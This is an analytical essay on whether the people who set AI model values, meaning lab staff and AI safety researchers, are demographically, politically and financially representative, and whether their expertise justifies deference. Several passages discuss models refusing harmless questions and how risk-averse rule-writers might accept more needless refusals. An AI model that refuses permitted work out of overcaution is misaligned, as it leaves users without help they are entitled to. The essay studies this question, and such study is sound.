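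Ingham and Wiens would leave the choice between two bridge designs to engineers. They object to deferring to experts only if competence goes together with other attributes that push decisions the wrong way. An engineer's class or gender probably has no effect on which design the engineer thinks will stand up, and a panel can exclude anyone with a stake in one of the bids. Some questions about AI values are like the bridge question. Lab staff should be better than other people at predicting whether a rule against bomb instructions will also make a model refuse chemistry homework, because that depends on how models learn. But a person's upbringing and politics may well affect whether they think the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without comment. A critic can therefore defer to the staff on the chemistry question but not on the tobacco question without contradiction.

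Opportunity matters for questions like the tobacco one because few people get the chance to write a model's rules. Getting hired plausibly requires a good degree, fluent English and the freedom to move to one of a few expensive cities. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone hired this way can see a doctor within days, and they write a rule that the model should answer questions about symptoms briefly and recommend a doctor. The rule is considerate, and nobody wrote it out of prejudice or to protect the company, but it is bad for a user who can't afford a doctor. It might be the right rule in a country with prompt free care, so the harm is contingent in Ingham and Wiens's sense.

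Motives may matter more, since most people with the right degrees don't apply to AI companies. Those who do may believe that AI will transform the world. That belief is a reason to spend years learning about AI, but it may also lead them to treat an ordinary decision about a chatbot as momentous, or to accept present harms for the sake of large benefits later. Ambition draws people into competitive jobs and could make them favour rules that colleagues will approve quickly. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to learn about safety and seek work on it, but they might give a small chance of disaster more weight than the daily annoyance of users whose harmless questions the model refuses.

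None of these is necessarily a fault. If AI does carry a serious risk of catastrophe, people who fear it may judge better than people who don't. But they would have had much of that fear before they entered the field, so their agreement about the risk is weaker evidence than it looks. An outsider can't tell how much of their opinion came from their expertise and how much of it led them to become experts.

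According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based authors of AI publications in 2024, and found the researchers significantly more optimistic about what AI would do for medical care, education and the economy. The result doesn't show whether they are optimistic because they know more or entered the field because they were optimistic. Published researchers also may not think like staff at the leading AI companies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers and the public, calls for separate study of the researchers who develop frontier systems.

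In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten dilemmas that set safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity against one another. In one, a user with little in savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter, and the model can either write it or first go through the consequences. People who rated themselves as more technically literate put slightly more weight on safety and slightly less on autonomy. The correlations were only 0.08 and −0.11, so technical literacy accounts for about one per cent of the variation in either value. The paper concludes that AI models are tracking the "builder demographic", but this is a guess, because the study did not survey any builders. If lab staff differ much from the public on these values, self-reported technical literacy explains little of the difference,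 and one would have to look at the particular people the companies hire.

### No reason to expect better

Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect the average competent voter to judge better than the average voter, not that competent voters judge worse. They say explicitly that their argument is no reason to endorse universal suffrage. Applied to AI, their conclusion is that the lab staff's superior knowledge gives the public no reason to expect better values from them. It doesn't show that the staff's values are worse, and it doesn't favour a public vote. Because their claim is modest, Ingham and Wiens endorse it outright, whereas Estlund said only that a reasonable person might believe his.

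Supporters of epistocracy could try to establish step 2 directly, by checking how often competent people choose the right option, but people disagree about which options are right. They could instead try to show that every attribute that accompanies competence is harmless or outweighed, but Ingham and Wiens think there are too many possible attributes and that these are too hard to observe. Brennan, for example, suggests simulating how the whole electorate would vote if it kept its demographic make-up but knew the facts. Ingham and Wiens answer that some other factor still explains why some people of the same race, class and gender learned the facts and others didn't, and that this factor may also affect their votes.

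Ingham and Wiens may overstate their case, though, in saying that there is no reason to prefer experts. Suppose that nobody knows which way the confounders point, and that they are equally likely to put experts 12 points behind other people or 12 points ahead. With the 10-point gain from competence, experts would be either 2 points worse or 22 points better, which averages to 10 points better. So ignorance about confounders makes the experts' advantage uncertain without removing it. Ingham and Wiens could reply that equal odds are themselves an assumption about facts that nobody has measured. That is fair, but it gives a cautious person only a reason to doubt the experts' advantage, which is a weaker conclusion than that there is no reason to prefer them.

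The objection's full conclusion requires reason to think either that confounding biases make experts' judgment worse or that the gain from competence is small. The gain may well be small for the moral trade-offs in a model specification, because the testable part of staff competence is mostly technical. The motives that lead people into AI work also give some reason to expect staff to lean one way, at least on questions such as how much everyday usefulness to give up for safety, but they don't show whether that lean is mistaken. The objection is therefore stronger against giving experts authority over trade-offs than against giving them authority over questions about how rules will work.

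Some ways of choosing experts avoid this bias. Ingham and Wiens discuss a lottery proposed by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, in which the state picks citizens at random, teaches them about the issues and lets only them vote. If everyone picked takes part, they differ from the public only in what they know, because they were selected before they learned it. Brennan adds an exam at the end, which would bring the bias back, since partisans might study harder for it. Elected representatives may also avoid the bias, on Landa and Pevnick's account. If voters choose people who are at least as likely as the average citizen to support good policies, and holding office gives those people a stronger incentive to become informed, they should end up judging better. Lab staff have the incentive to learn, but nobody outside the company tests whether their judgement on questions of value was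 at least average when they were hired.

### Individual errors and shared errors

The argument so far concerns the average member of a group, but a group can judge much better than its average member. Ingham and Wiens set this possibility aside, but it is an obvious reply for a company that has many people review its rules. If one reviewer is too strict and another too lenient, their mistakes may cancel out. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which Mulligan applied to democratic voters. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that supporters of expert rule could also use the theorem, with only experts voting. They add that real voters almost never satisfy its assumptions of independence and competence, though theorists have weakened these. They also note that the theorem makes sense only if there is a fact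 about which answer is right.

A shared blind spot breaks the assumption that experts err independently. In the invented example, suppose the blind spot affects only a third of the questions and lowers accuracy on those by 60 points, an average loss of 20 points across all questions. On the other two-thirds, every expert is right 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 experts who err independently will almost never be wrong. On the affected third, the seven experts in ten with the blind spot are right only 10 per cent of the time. This brings the average expert down to 28 per cent, so the majority is almost always wrong. The panel as a whole gets about 67 per cent of the questions right, and adding another thousand experts from the same pool won't improve on that.

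In a group of 101 non-experts, each person is weaker than the experts on most questions, but only one in ten has the blind spot, so the average non-expert is still right 54 per cent of the time on the affected third. A majority vote of the group would get about 92 per cent of all the questions right, and a larger group would do better still. The experts' deficit grows from 2 points as individuals to about 25 as a group. This assumes that the public's remaining errors are independent, which is often not true of real publics. The experts might well do better if the public had a widespread blind spot of its own.

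Likewise, hiring more raters makes the reward model's scores steadier but does not correct a misreading that most raters share.

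## Backgrounds and politics of frontier lab staff

The people who set AI values may share a blind spot. That depends partly on who they are, and their employers publish very little about this.

### What the companies publish

For about a decade the big technology companies published regular reports on the race and gender of their workforces. UnHerd (2025) reported in November that Google, Microsoft and Meta had quietly stopped. According to SightsIn Plus, a human-resources news site, Google's last report covered data up to 2023 and Meta's up to 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI do not appear to have published a comparable series.

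Even the old reports covered whole companies, so Google's figures combined advertising sales staff with DeepMind researchers. According to Fortune (2025), Google's last reported workforce was 5.7 per cent Black and 7.5 per cent Latino, compared with roughly 13 and 20 per cent of the American population. Between 2020 and 2024, women's share of Google's leadership rose from 26.7 to 32.8 per cent, and Black people's share rose from 2.6 to 5.1 per cent.

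Outsiders cannot look up how many of the people who approve OpenAI's Model Spec are women, or how many of those who train Claude grew up outside the United States. The available evidence is about groups that only partly overlap with lab staff, such as people whom American employers hire for AI jobs, company directors, published researchers, and staff who donate to politicians.

### Gender, education, age and race

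The most recent hiring figures come from LinkedIn's August 2026 analysis of its members' profiles. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, women made up 26 per cent of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires into other occupations. Men took 82 per cent of the jobs with the title "member of technical staff", a title AI labs commonly give to people who do both research and engineering.

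These figures are shares of one year's hires, and the whole workforce could be more or less male. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, writes that women make up 20 per cent of heads of AI, while the journalist Josie Cox gives the same number as a share of hires.

LinkedIn also compared firms across 27 countries, counting as AI companies those where at least a tenth of jobs were explicitly AI-related. This definition includes many firms that have never trained a large model. Cox reports that women held 29 per cent of entry-level AI jobs at these companies and 13 per cent of executive AI roles. After LinkedIn controlled for country, type of role and other factors, women's share was still about five percentage points lower at AI companies than elsewhere, and nearly ten points lower in AI jobs than in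 other jobs.

None of these figures is specific to OpenAI or Anthropic. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI site, also cautions that LinkedIn members report their own skills and that LinkedIn covers some countries' workforces much better than others. The figure for members of technical staff is probably the closest to the labs' research teams, but other people also help set values. OpenAI says that its policy, legal and communications staff contribute to the Model Spec, and a woman, Amanda Askell, wrote most of Claude's constitution. The group that decides what a model should refuse may therefore be less male than the group that trains it. Axios reports a roughly even split between men and women among data annotators.

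The Information reported that a female OpenAI employee circulated a memo to other women at the company after the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the head of safety systems, Lilian Weng, had both left. She argued that managers should give more visible leadership positions to women and nonbinary staff who were already playing a big role behind the scenes. The memo shows that some staff saw a problem, but not how large it was.

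The imbalance is wider on company boards. Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California*, describes a report from the office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the wife of California's governor, on the boards of 140 of the best-funded AI companies based in the state. Women held 15 per cent of the seats on private companies' boards, and more than 40 per cent of those boards had no women. Women held 9 per cent of seats at companies with $50 million to $99 million in funding, and 19 per cent at those with more than $100 million. Hinchliffe attributes the pattern partly to founders and investors holding most of the seats, since women are scarce in both groups. Directors usually appoint the chief executives who decide who writes model specifications.

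AI workers differ from the public more in education than in gender. CIO Dive reports from the same LinkedIn study that 91 per cent of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, which most American adults lack. The share is above 95 per cent in the highest-paying positions. Mill wanted to give graduates extra votes.

The data on age and location cover AI researchers, many of whom don't work at frontier labs. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed AI researchers, of whom 68 per cent were 35 or younger and two out of 541 were over 65. Of those who answered the question about gender, 85 per cent were men and 10 per cent were women. North America and Europe accounted for 78 per cent of the sample, and one respondent lived in Africa. People who answer a survey about machine consciousness may not be typical even of researchers, but that bias would have to be large for researchers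 as a whole to resemble the people who use chatbots.

The Pew Research Center received too few answers from Black and Hispanic experts in its 2024 survey to report their views separately. Pew attributed this to the make-up of the field, but warned that it had not designed the survey to measure the AI workforce. There are no reliable figures on staff nationality for any of the five companies. This matters because the models serve users all over the world, and people's sense of what is rude, private or blasphemous depends a good deal on where they grew up.

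### Political donations in 2026

US campaigns must report the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than a small amount, so lab employees' larger political donations are public. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, used these filings in *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* to count donations from AI company staff to campaigns up to the end of March 2026. It found 302 donations totalling more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees, and 162 totalling more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees. Many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety.

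The two candidates who received the most money from Anthropic's staff had both written AI laws. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress, was the main author of the RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting duties on the largest developers. Scott Wiener had led a similar effort in California. Transformer suggests that effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good, may partly explain the scale of the giving. Transformer disclosed that employees of its own main donor, Coefficient Giving, gave to the same candidates.

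OpenAI's president and some of its employees gave money to opposite sides. The president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The network spent about $8 million against Bores. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in filings from January 2025 to June 2026 that 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores $86,000 and 17 had given Wiener $93,000.

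Seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group set up partly to counter Brockman's network (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of it. Staff had already pressed the company's head of global affairs about its relationship with Leading the Future at a meeting in May. OpenAI says it has given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and that employees act in a personal capacity.

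Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their employer. By mid-October 2026, Transformer had recorded $40 million from the company to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and $5.29 million from individual employees to AI-related political causes, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees who give to a cause their company also funds may be acting from conviction, loyalty or both, and the filings don't show which. The OpenAI gifts are better evidence of the donors' beliefs, because those donors gave to the side opposing their own company's president.

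Some of these donors also set AI values directly. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, gave $7,000 to Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law who was running for Congress. Jared Kaplan, another listed author, contributed to AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic created for its employees' donations.

Recorded donations by lab staff lean Democratic. Transformer lists about $780,000 given by Anthropic staff directly to seven candidates, all Democrats. Another $105,000 went to a super PAC that supports Republicans who favour AI safety rules, and Transformer expects AnthroPAC to give to both parties. By early June, Transformer had found $274,451 in donations from employees across all of Google, about 7 per cent of which went to the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. Leaders' donations can also differ from those of their staff. Mission Local reports that the Brockmans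 also gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.

Mission Local found at least $320,000 in donations from DeepMind employees, but one engineer gave $250,000 of that. It reported no figures for staff at Meta or xAI. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but his spending is not evidence of the politics of xAI's engineers.

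Bores lost his primary in June, and Wiener and Rutinel won their seats in November. Committees disclose gifts from the last weeks of a campaign only in their post-election reports, so the October totals are not final.

### Why donors are a poor sample

A few people gave most of the money. Six people, including Amodei, gave about four-fifths of the $5.29 million that Transformer recorded from individuals at Anthropic. In Transformer's June figures for OpenAI, Brockman's own $12.5 million made up 99 per cent of the total, so judging the staff by dollars would have suggested that they opposed strict regulation. Counting donors is more sensible than counting dollars, but there are few donors. Transformer's average of more than $12,500 per donating Anthropic employee implies only about 70 donors by the end of March.

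Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and 70 of them, a little over 2 per cent, give to candidates who favour AI regulation. Donation filings alone can't show whether the share of employees who favour regulation is 2 per cent, nearly all of them, or somewhere in between.

The 70 are also unusual in ways that probably affect their opinions. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these are workers with strong political views, money to give "and presumably job security". Federal law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from donating, so staff on work visas cannot appear in the records. Campaigns also don't have to itemise people who give less than $200 in total. Employees who disagree with their company's position may avoid donating because the public record names their employer, although some at OpenAI donated anyway.

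Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker matches donors to companies by the employer they report. Some reports are wrong, and one person was listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations made after leaving for Anthropic in 2024. More importantly, the October figures cover only recipients with some connection to AI politics. An engineer who gave to a Republican because of taxes or abortion would not show up, so the figures exaggerate how much lab employees' politics center on AI and may exaggerate how Democratic they are.

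The records do show that some lab staff, many of them in safety work, care enough about AI regulation to spend thousands of dollars on it. Most voters have other priorities. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher who gave to Wiener, said that people are "reasonably preoccupied with putting food on the table and making car payments". This difference in priorities could affect a model's rules even if everyone agreed on the facts, because somebody has to decide which risks justify refusing a request.

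### AI experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares experts' opinions with the public's more directly, using 2024 surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
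| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI affects their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Public opinion of AI has not improved since then. In June 2026, 52 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew figures reported by SSRS, a polling firm. There seems to be no equally recent survey of experts. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still relied on the 2024 data.

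Pew drew its "AI experts" from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of which covered policy, social science and ethics, so they are not a sample of lab staff. Pew did not weight their answers, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Lab employees may be more trusting still, since they chose to work at a lab, but nobody has published a survey that would show whether they are.

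The survey also allows a rough test of Estlund's demographic correction. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. If half the experts had been women, and each sex had answered as it did, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56. The figure for the public was 17 per cent, so balancing the sexes would close only about a sixth of the gap between experts and the public. Among women in general, 12 per cent were optimistic, a third of the share among women experts.

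Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The lab employees who gave money to Bores and Wiener sided with the public on that question, and an NBC exit poll in November found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Staff can therefore differ from the public in optimism or education and still want much the same laws.

### What an unrepresentative staff does and doesn't prove

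These facts partly support the premise in Estlund's argument that people who set AI values disproportionately have certain backgrounds and beliefs. The evidence is strong on education, good on gender in technical jobs, suggestive on politics and nearly absent on nationality. It is weaker for any particular company than for the industry as a whole.

The next premise, that some of these traits damage judgement, needs different evidence. LinkedIn's data can show that men are overrepresented, but being a man is not a blind spot, and hiring figures don't measure how much harm a blind spot does. The experts' optimism can't yet be called a mistake either, because Pew asked about the next 20 years. Their answers can't be checked until 2044 and may turn out to be right.

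A critic could instead look for a rule that the staff's background has made worse, like the hypothetical one about recommending a doctor. The hiring data gives a reason to check such rules, but judging a rule mistaken requires reading it and seeing how it works for the people it affects.

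## Backgrounds and beliefs of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and many of them worry most about future systems that people could no longer control. One 2025 estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. Yet they help write model specifications, design tests for dangerous abilities, and advise governments. Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, whom Anthropic lists as authors of Claude's constitution, both used to work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving that has funded much of the field's work. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the field's way of thinking as driving much of today's research and policymaking. If people in this small, influential group share a blind spot, it could affect many rules.

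### Effective altruists and rationalists

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AI as capable as humans could threaten humanity's existence. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, who try to reason better, partly by assigning probabilities to their beliefs. Effective altruists came to the subject through the moral argument that, if humanity has a long future, even a small cut in the chance of extinction protects an enormous number of people who haven't been born yet. Many concluded that preventing extinction was among the best uses of their money or careers.

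The two groups created much of the field's infrastructure, including forums, career advice, forecasting platforms and prizes. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this infrastructure in a 2024 ethnography. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings as a close-knit network with its own jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, outsized influence on policy, and some risk of everyone thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by working outside it, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

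The effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey, the largest source on who effective altruists are, had 2,078 respondents. Of these, 69 per cent were men and 26 per cent women, three-quarters were white and 10 per cent Asian, and the median age was 31. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12 per cent in the centre, 7 per cent as libertarians and under 5 per cent on the right. Almost 30 per cent had attended one of the world's 25 top-ranked universities. About a quarter were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, far more than in the general population, which could matter in deciding how a chatbot should discuss factory farming.

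About 40 per cent fewer people answered than in 2022, and a change in who answers can look like a change in the movement. The survey team could track some people between surveys. Of those who had called themselves left-wing in 2022, 77 per cent did not reappear, against 74 per cent of centrists, so the fall doesn't look like the result of left-wing people leaving en masse. Nobody knows the movement's make-up, though, and the team suspects that less committed members answer less often.

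These figures are only a proxy for AI safety researchers, since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and many safety researchers have nothing to do with the movement.

### A survey of alignment researchers

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report a smaller survey from early 2024 of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They recruited respondents for the consultancy AE Studio by posting on LessWrong and offering a $40 donation to charity for each eligible reply. Respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 per cent helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30. Men made up 84 per cent and outnumbered women by about nine to one. Roughly 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four respondents called themselves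 conservative.

Berg and colleagues also gave AI safety researchers a questionnaire that scores people on three moral outlooks. Traditionalism means valuing authority, loyalty and a community's customs. Compassion means valuing care for the vulnerable and fairness according to need. Liberty means valuing individual freedom and resisting government control. The AI safety researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their liberty scores were spread out on both sides of the middle.

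The low score on traditionalism is the most relevant to setting AI values, because many chatbot users care about authority and custom. For example, a father might ask for help explaining a religious dress rule to his daughter. A reviewer who gives custom little weight may treat the request as a sign of family conflict and want the model to add a caution. A reviewer who shares the father's outlook may find the caution insulting. The two could disagree even if they had the same information about the family and the model. The survey can't show which of them is right, but it suggests that few people in the field shared the father's outlook.

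Respondents gave their own opinions and then predicted their colleagues' opinions. They predicted well which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but did much worse on other subjects. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. They wrongly expected colleagues to see safety work and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. They also overestimated how highly their colleagues valued sheer intelligence, by a factor of about two and a half.

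Such mistakes could affect how a group makes rules. For example, a rule may pass unopposed if each reviewer privately thinks it too strict but believes the others favour it. Nobody has shown that this happens at an AI company, and the survey is more than two years old. Respondents described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thought leaders.

### Who is entering the field

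The newest demographic figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people per round with mentors in AI safety research. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender were 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people. Women's share of applicants rose from 24 to 31 per cent over the last four rounds, though it had already been about 28 per cent in summer 2024. Men therefore make up a much smaller share of MATS applicants than of the researchers who answered the 2024 survey.

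The change is harder to see among successful applicants. In summer 2026, 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women passed the mentors' bar, a difference that could be due to chance. Women were 28 per cent of those who passed, compared with 30 per cent three rounds earlier. With only a few dozen successful applicants in some rounds, these shares fluctuate too much to infer either progress or bias.

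Selection may matter more for beliefs than for gender. MATS (2026) reports that, of all the types of reference an applicant can supply, one from an AI safety organisation correlates most strongly with being selected. Such a reference only modestly predicts mentors' later evaluations, and other parts of the application mostly account for that relationship. The preference is understandable because some referees know an applicant's work unusually well, but it favours people who already have connections in the field. In a 2025 survey, most of the MATS alumni who replied said they worked for AI safety organisations, though MATS warns that successful and committed alumni were more likely to reply.

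### How likely safety leaders think disaster is

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Half the estimates were between 14 and 50 per cent, and none was below 5 per cent.

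The question covered all causes, not only AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The median of 25 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

Other groups give a much wider range of answers. In an earlier forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding answers of zero, their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. That question was narrower, which explains part of the difference, but not why nobody at the summit thought the danger remote.

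Few AI researchers in general name existential risk or alignment as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7) were all more common answers. When given a list of possible harms, the researchers had the same top three as the British public, namely disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

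These answers don't convert into probabilities, because a person may think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about losing a job next year. Over three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, and few of those invited replied. The survey shows that safety leaders' chief concern is unusual among AI researchers, but not how much lower other researchers would put the odds of extinction.

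People with the same moral values can still choose different rules for a model if they estimate risks differently. Suppose two reviewers are deciding whether a model should refuse a certain kind of chemistry question. They agree on how bad a disaster would be and on how much a needless refusal harms a student. One thinks that answering adds one chance in a million of a disaster, and the other thinks it adds 25 in a million. If each weighs these harms consistently, the second reviewer will accept 25 times as many needless refusals. An outsider might mistake this difference in risk estimates for a disagreement about how much students matter.

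### Did they learn to worry, or join because they worried?

Ingham and Wiens's point about motives fits this field unusually well, since safety researchers may have learned about AI because they were already worried.

An invented example shows how strongly self-selection can shape the field's beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people finish degrees in machine learning, and 100 of them think AI may well cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that 20 of those 100 go into safety research, along with 9 of the other 900. More than two-thirds of the new researchers then hold that view, compared with a tenth of the graduates, though none of them has learned anything new since graduating. People who study the arguments for AI risk and find them weak will probably work on something else, so nobody counts them as safety experts.

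The available data don't show whether thinking about advanced AI makes researchers more worried about it or whether worried researchers think about it more. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had thought more about human-level AI rated its existential risks higher. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 per cent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1 per cent of those who didn't. Both findings fit either explanation. A better test would ask students to estimate the risks before they chose a field and ask the same people again years later, including those who had left the field.

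One researcher also objected that the summit's organisers had partly invited people who already shared a cluster of ideas, given them essays by the central figures behind those ideas, and then polled them. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that a meeting about existential risk selects people who take it seriously, but doubted that the essays had changed many answers.

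### Catastrophe and present harms

Critics see the field's priorities as evidence of its skew. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues that the concern with catastrophe has shaped the frontier safety frameworks that leading developers publish. These frameworks require a company to apply specified safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Harms outside these conditions trigger no duty, however many people they affect. On this account, a model that served Black users badly could pass every test. The paper adds that companies designed the frameworks internally, without consulting the affected communities.

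This charge is more precise than a complaint about what researchers discuss, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks. But companies address some everyday harms in other documents, such as Google's guidelines for Gemini, so leaving them out of one document doesn't prove neglect. A critic needs to show that those other rules have less force, for example that a company would delay a model's release over a weapons test result but not over unequal treatment.

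In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and should not be defined by catastrophic risks from future systems. Under their definition, work on bias and privacy is also safety work. In practice, safety and ethics researchers have little to do with each other. *Mind the Gap!* examined a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that research in each field connects mostly to other research in the same field, with fragile connections between the two.

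The researchers' gender may explain a little of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men named bias as their main worry. At those rates, 4.4 per cent of a group that is nine-tenths male would name bias, compared with 6 per cent of an evenly balanced group. Hiring more women could improve the field's judgement in other ways, but it wouldn't by itself shift the field's main worry from extinction to discrimination.

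Defenders of the field have evidence against one version of the charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which participants remained concerned about current harms after reading dramatic warnings. But the experiments measured the public's attention, and a company's safety team has limited time, so testing for one kind of harm can leave less time for another.

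Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They partly blame psychological barriers, such as a reluctance to think about death and a poor grasp of exponential growth. If they are right about those barriers, the public's lower concern about extinction is no more reliable a guide to the risk than the researchers' higher concern.

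The standard reply to the charge is that a concern can be correct whoever holds it. *Whose Safety?* repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the field's intellectual roots to the eugenics movement. Even if this history is accurate, it doesn't refute an estimate of the danger from AI. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and people who reject eugenics still use their methods. The history may help explain whom the field overlooks, but finding out whether the field has exaggerated the risk would still require examining the risk itself.

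This reply answers people who say the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't answer the demographic objection, which is about authority. Safety researchers who want a model to refuse certain questions about pathogens can show outsiders the evidence, such as a test in which the model's answers helped novices. Outsiders can assess that evidence regardless of who collected it. If the researchers instead point out that most safety experts favour the refusal, self-selection becomes relevant, because many of those experts might have favoured it before they knew anything about the model.

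The reply is even weaker on priorities. A researcher can know how a model could help someone make a weapon without knowing how many hours of testing to move from discrimination to weapons. That decision depends on the odds of disaster, about which the field is unusually pessimistic, and on how to weigh a possible harm to everyone against a present harm to some.

Safety leaders' priorities can change, however. At the February summit, 73 per cent wanted more resources devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger of AI systems taking over on their own. Concentrated power is also one of the critics' complaints about the AI industry, and 4 per cent of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey named it as their greatest worry, slightly more than the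 share who named extinction.

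## Money, equity and careers as sources of bias

People at the same lab may disagree about politics, religion and the risks of AI, but the same company pays them, usually partly in its own shares. Estlund would count this shared financial interest as another way a group can be unrepresentative. Shared financial interests are easier to document than shared beliefs, because a company has to disclose a good deal about its finances before it sells shares to the public.

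### What staff own

Labs typically pay technical staff a salary plus equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. The equity vests, meaning employees earn it gradually. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a schedule that many technology companies use. Under that schedule, someone awarded 20,000 shares gets nothing if they leave after 11 months, 5,000 shares after a year, and all of them after four. OpenAI's terms may differ from person to person. Staff with unvested equity have a reason to stay and to keep on good terms with the company.

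Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. According to *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), current and former OpenAI employees sold about $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024 at a company valuation of $157 billion. They sold $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion in August 2026 at $852 billion. The company's value rose more than fivefold in under two years, though the price of each share rose less because OpenAI issued new ones.

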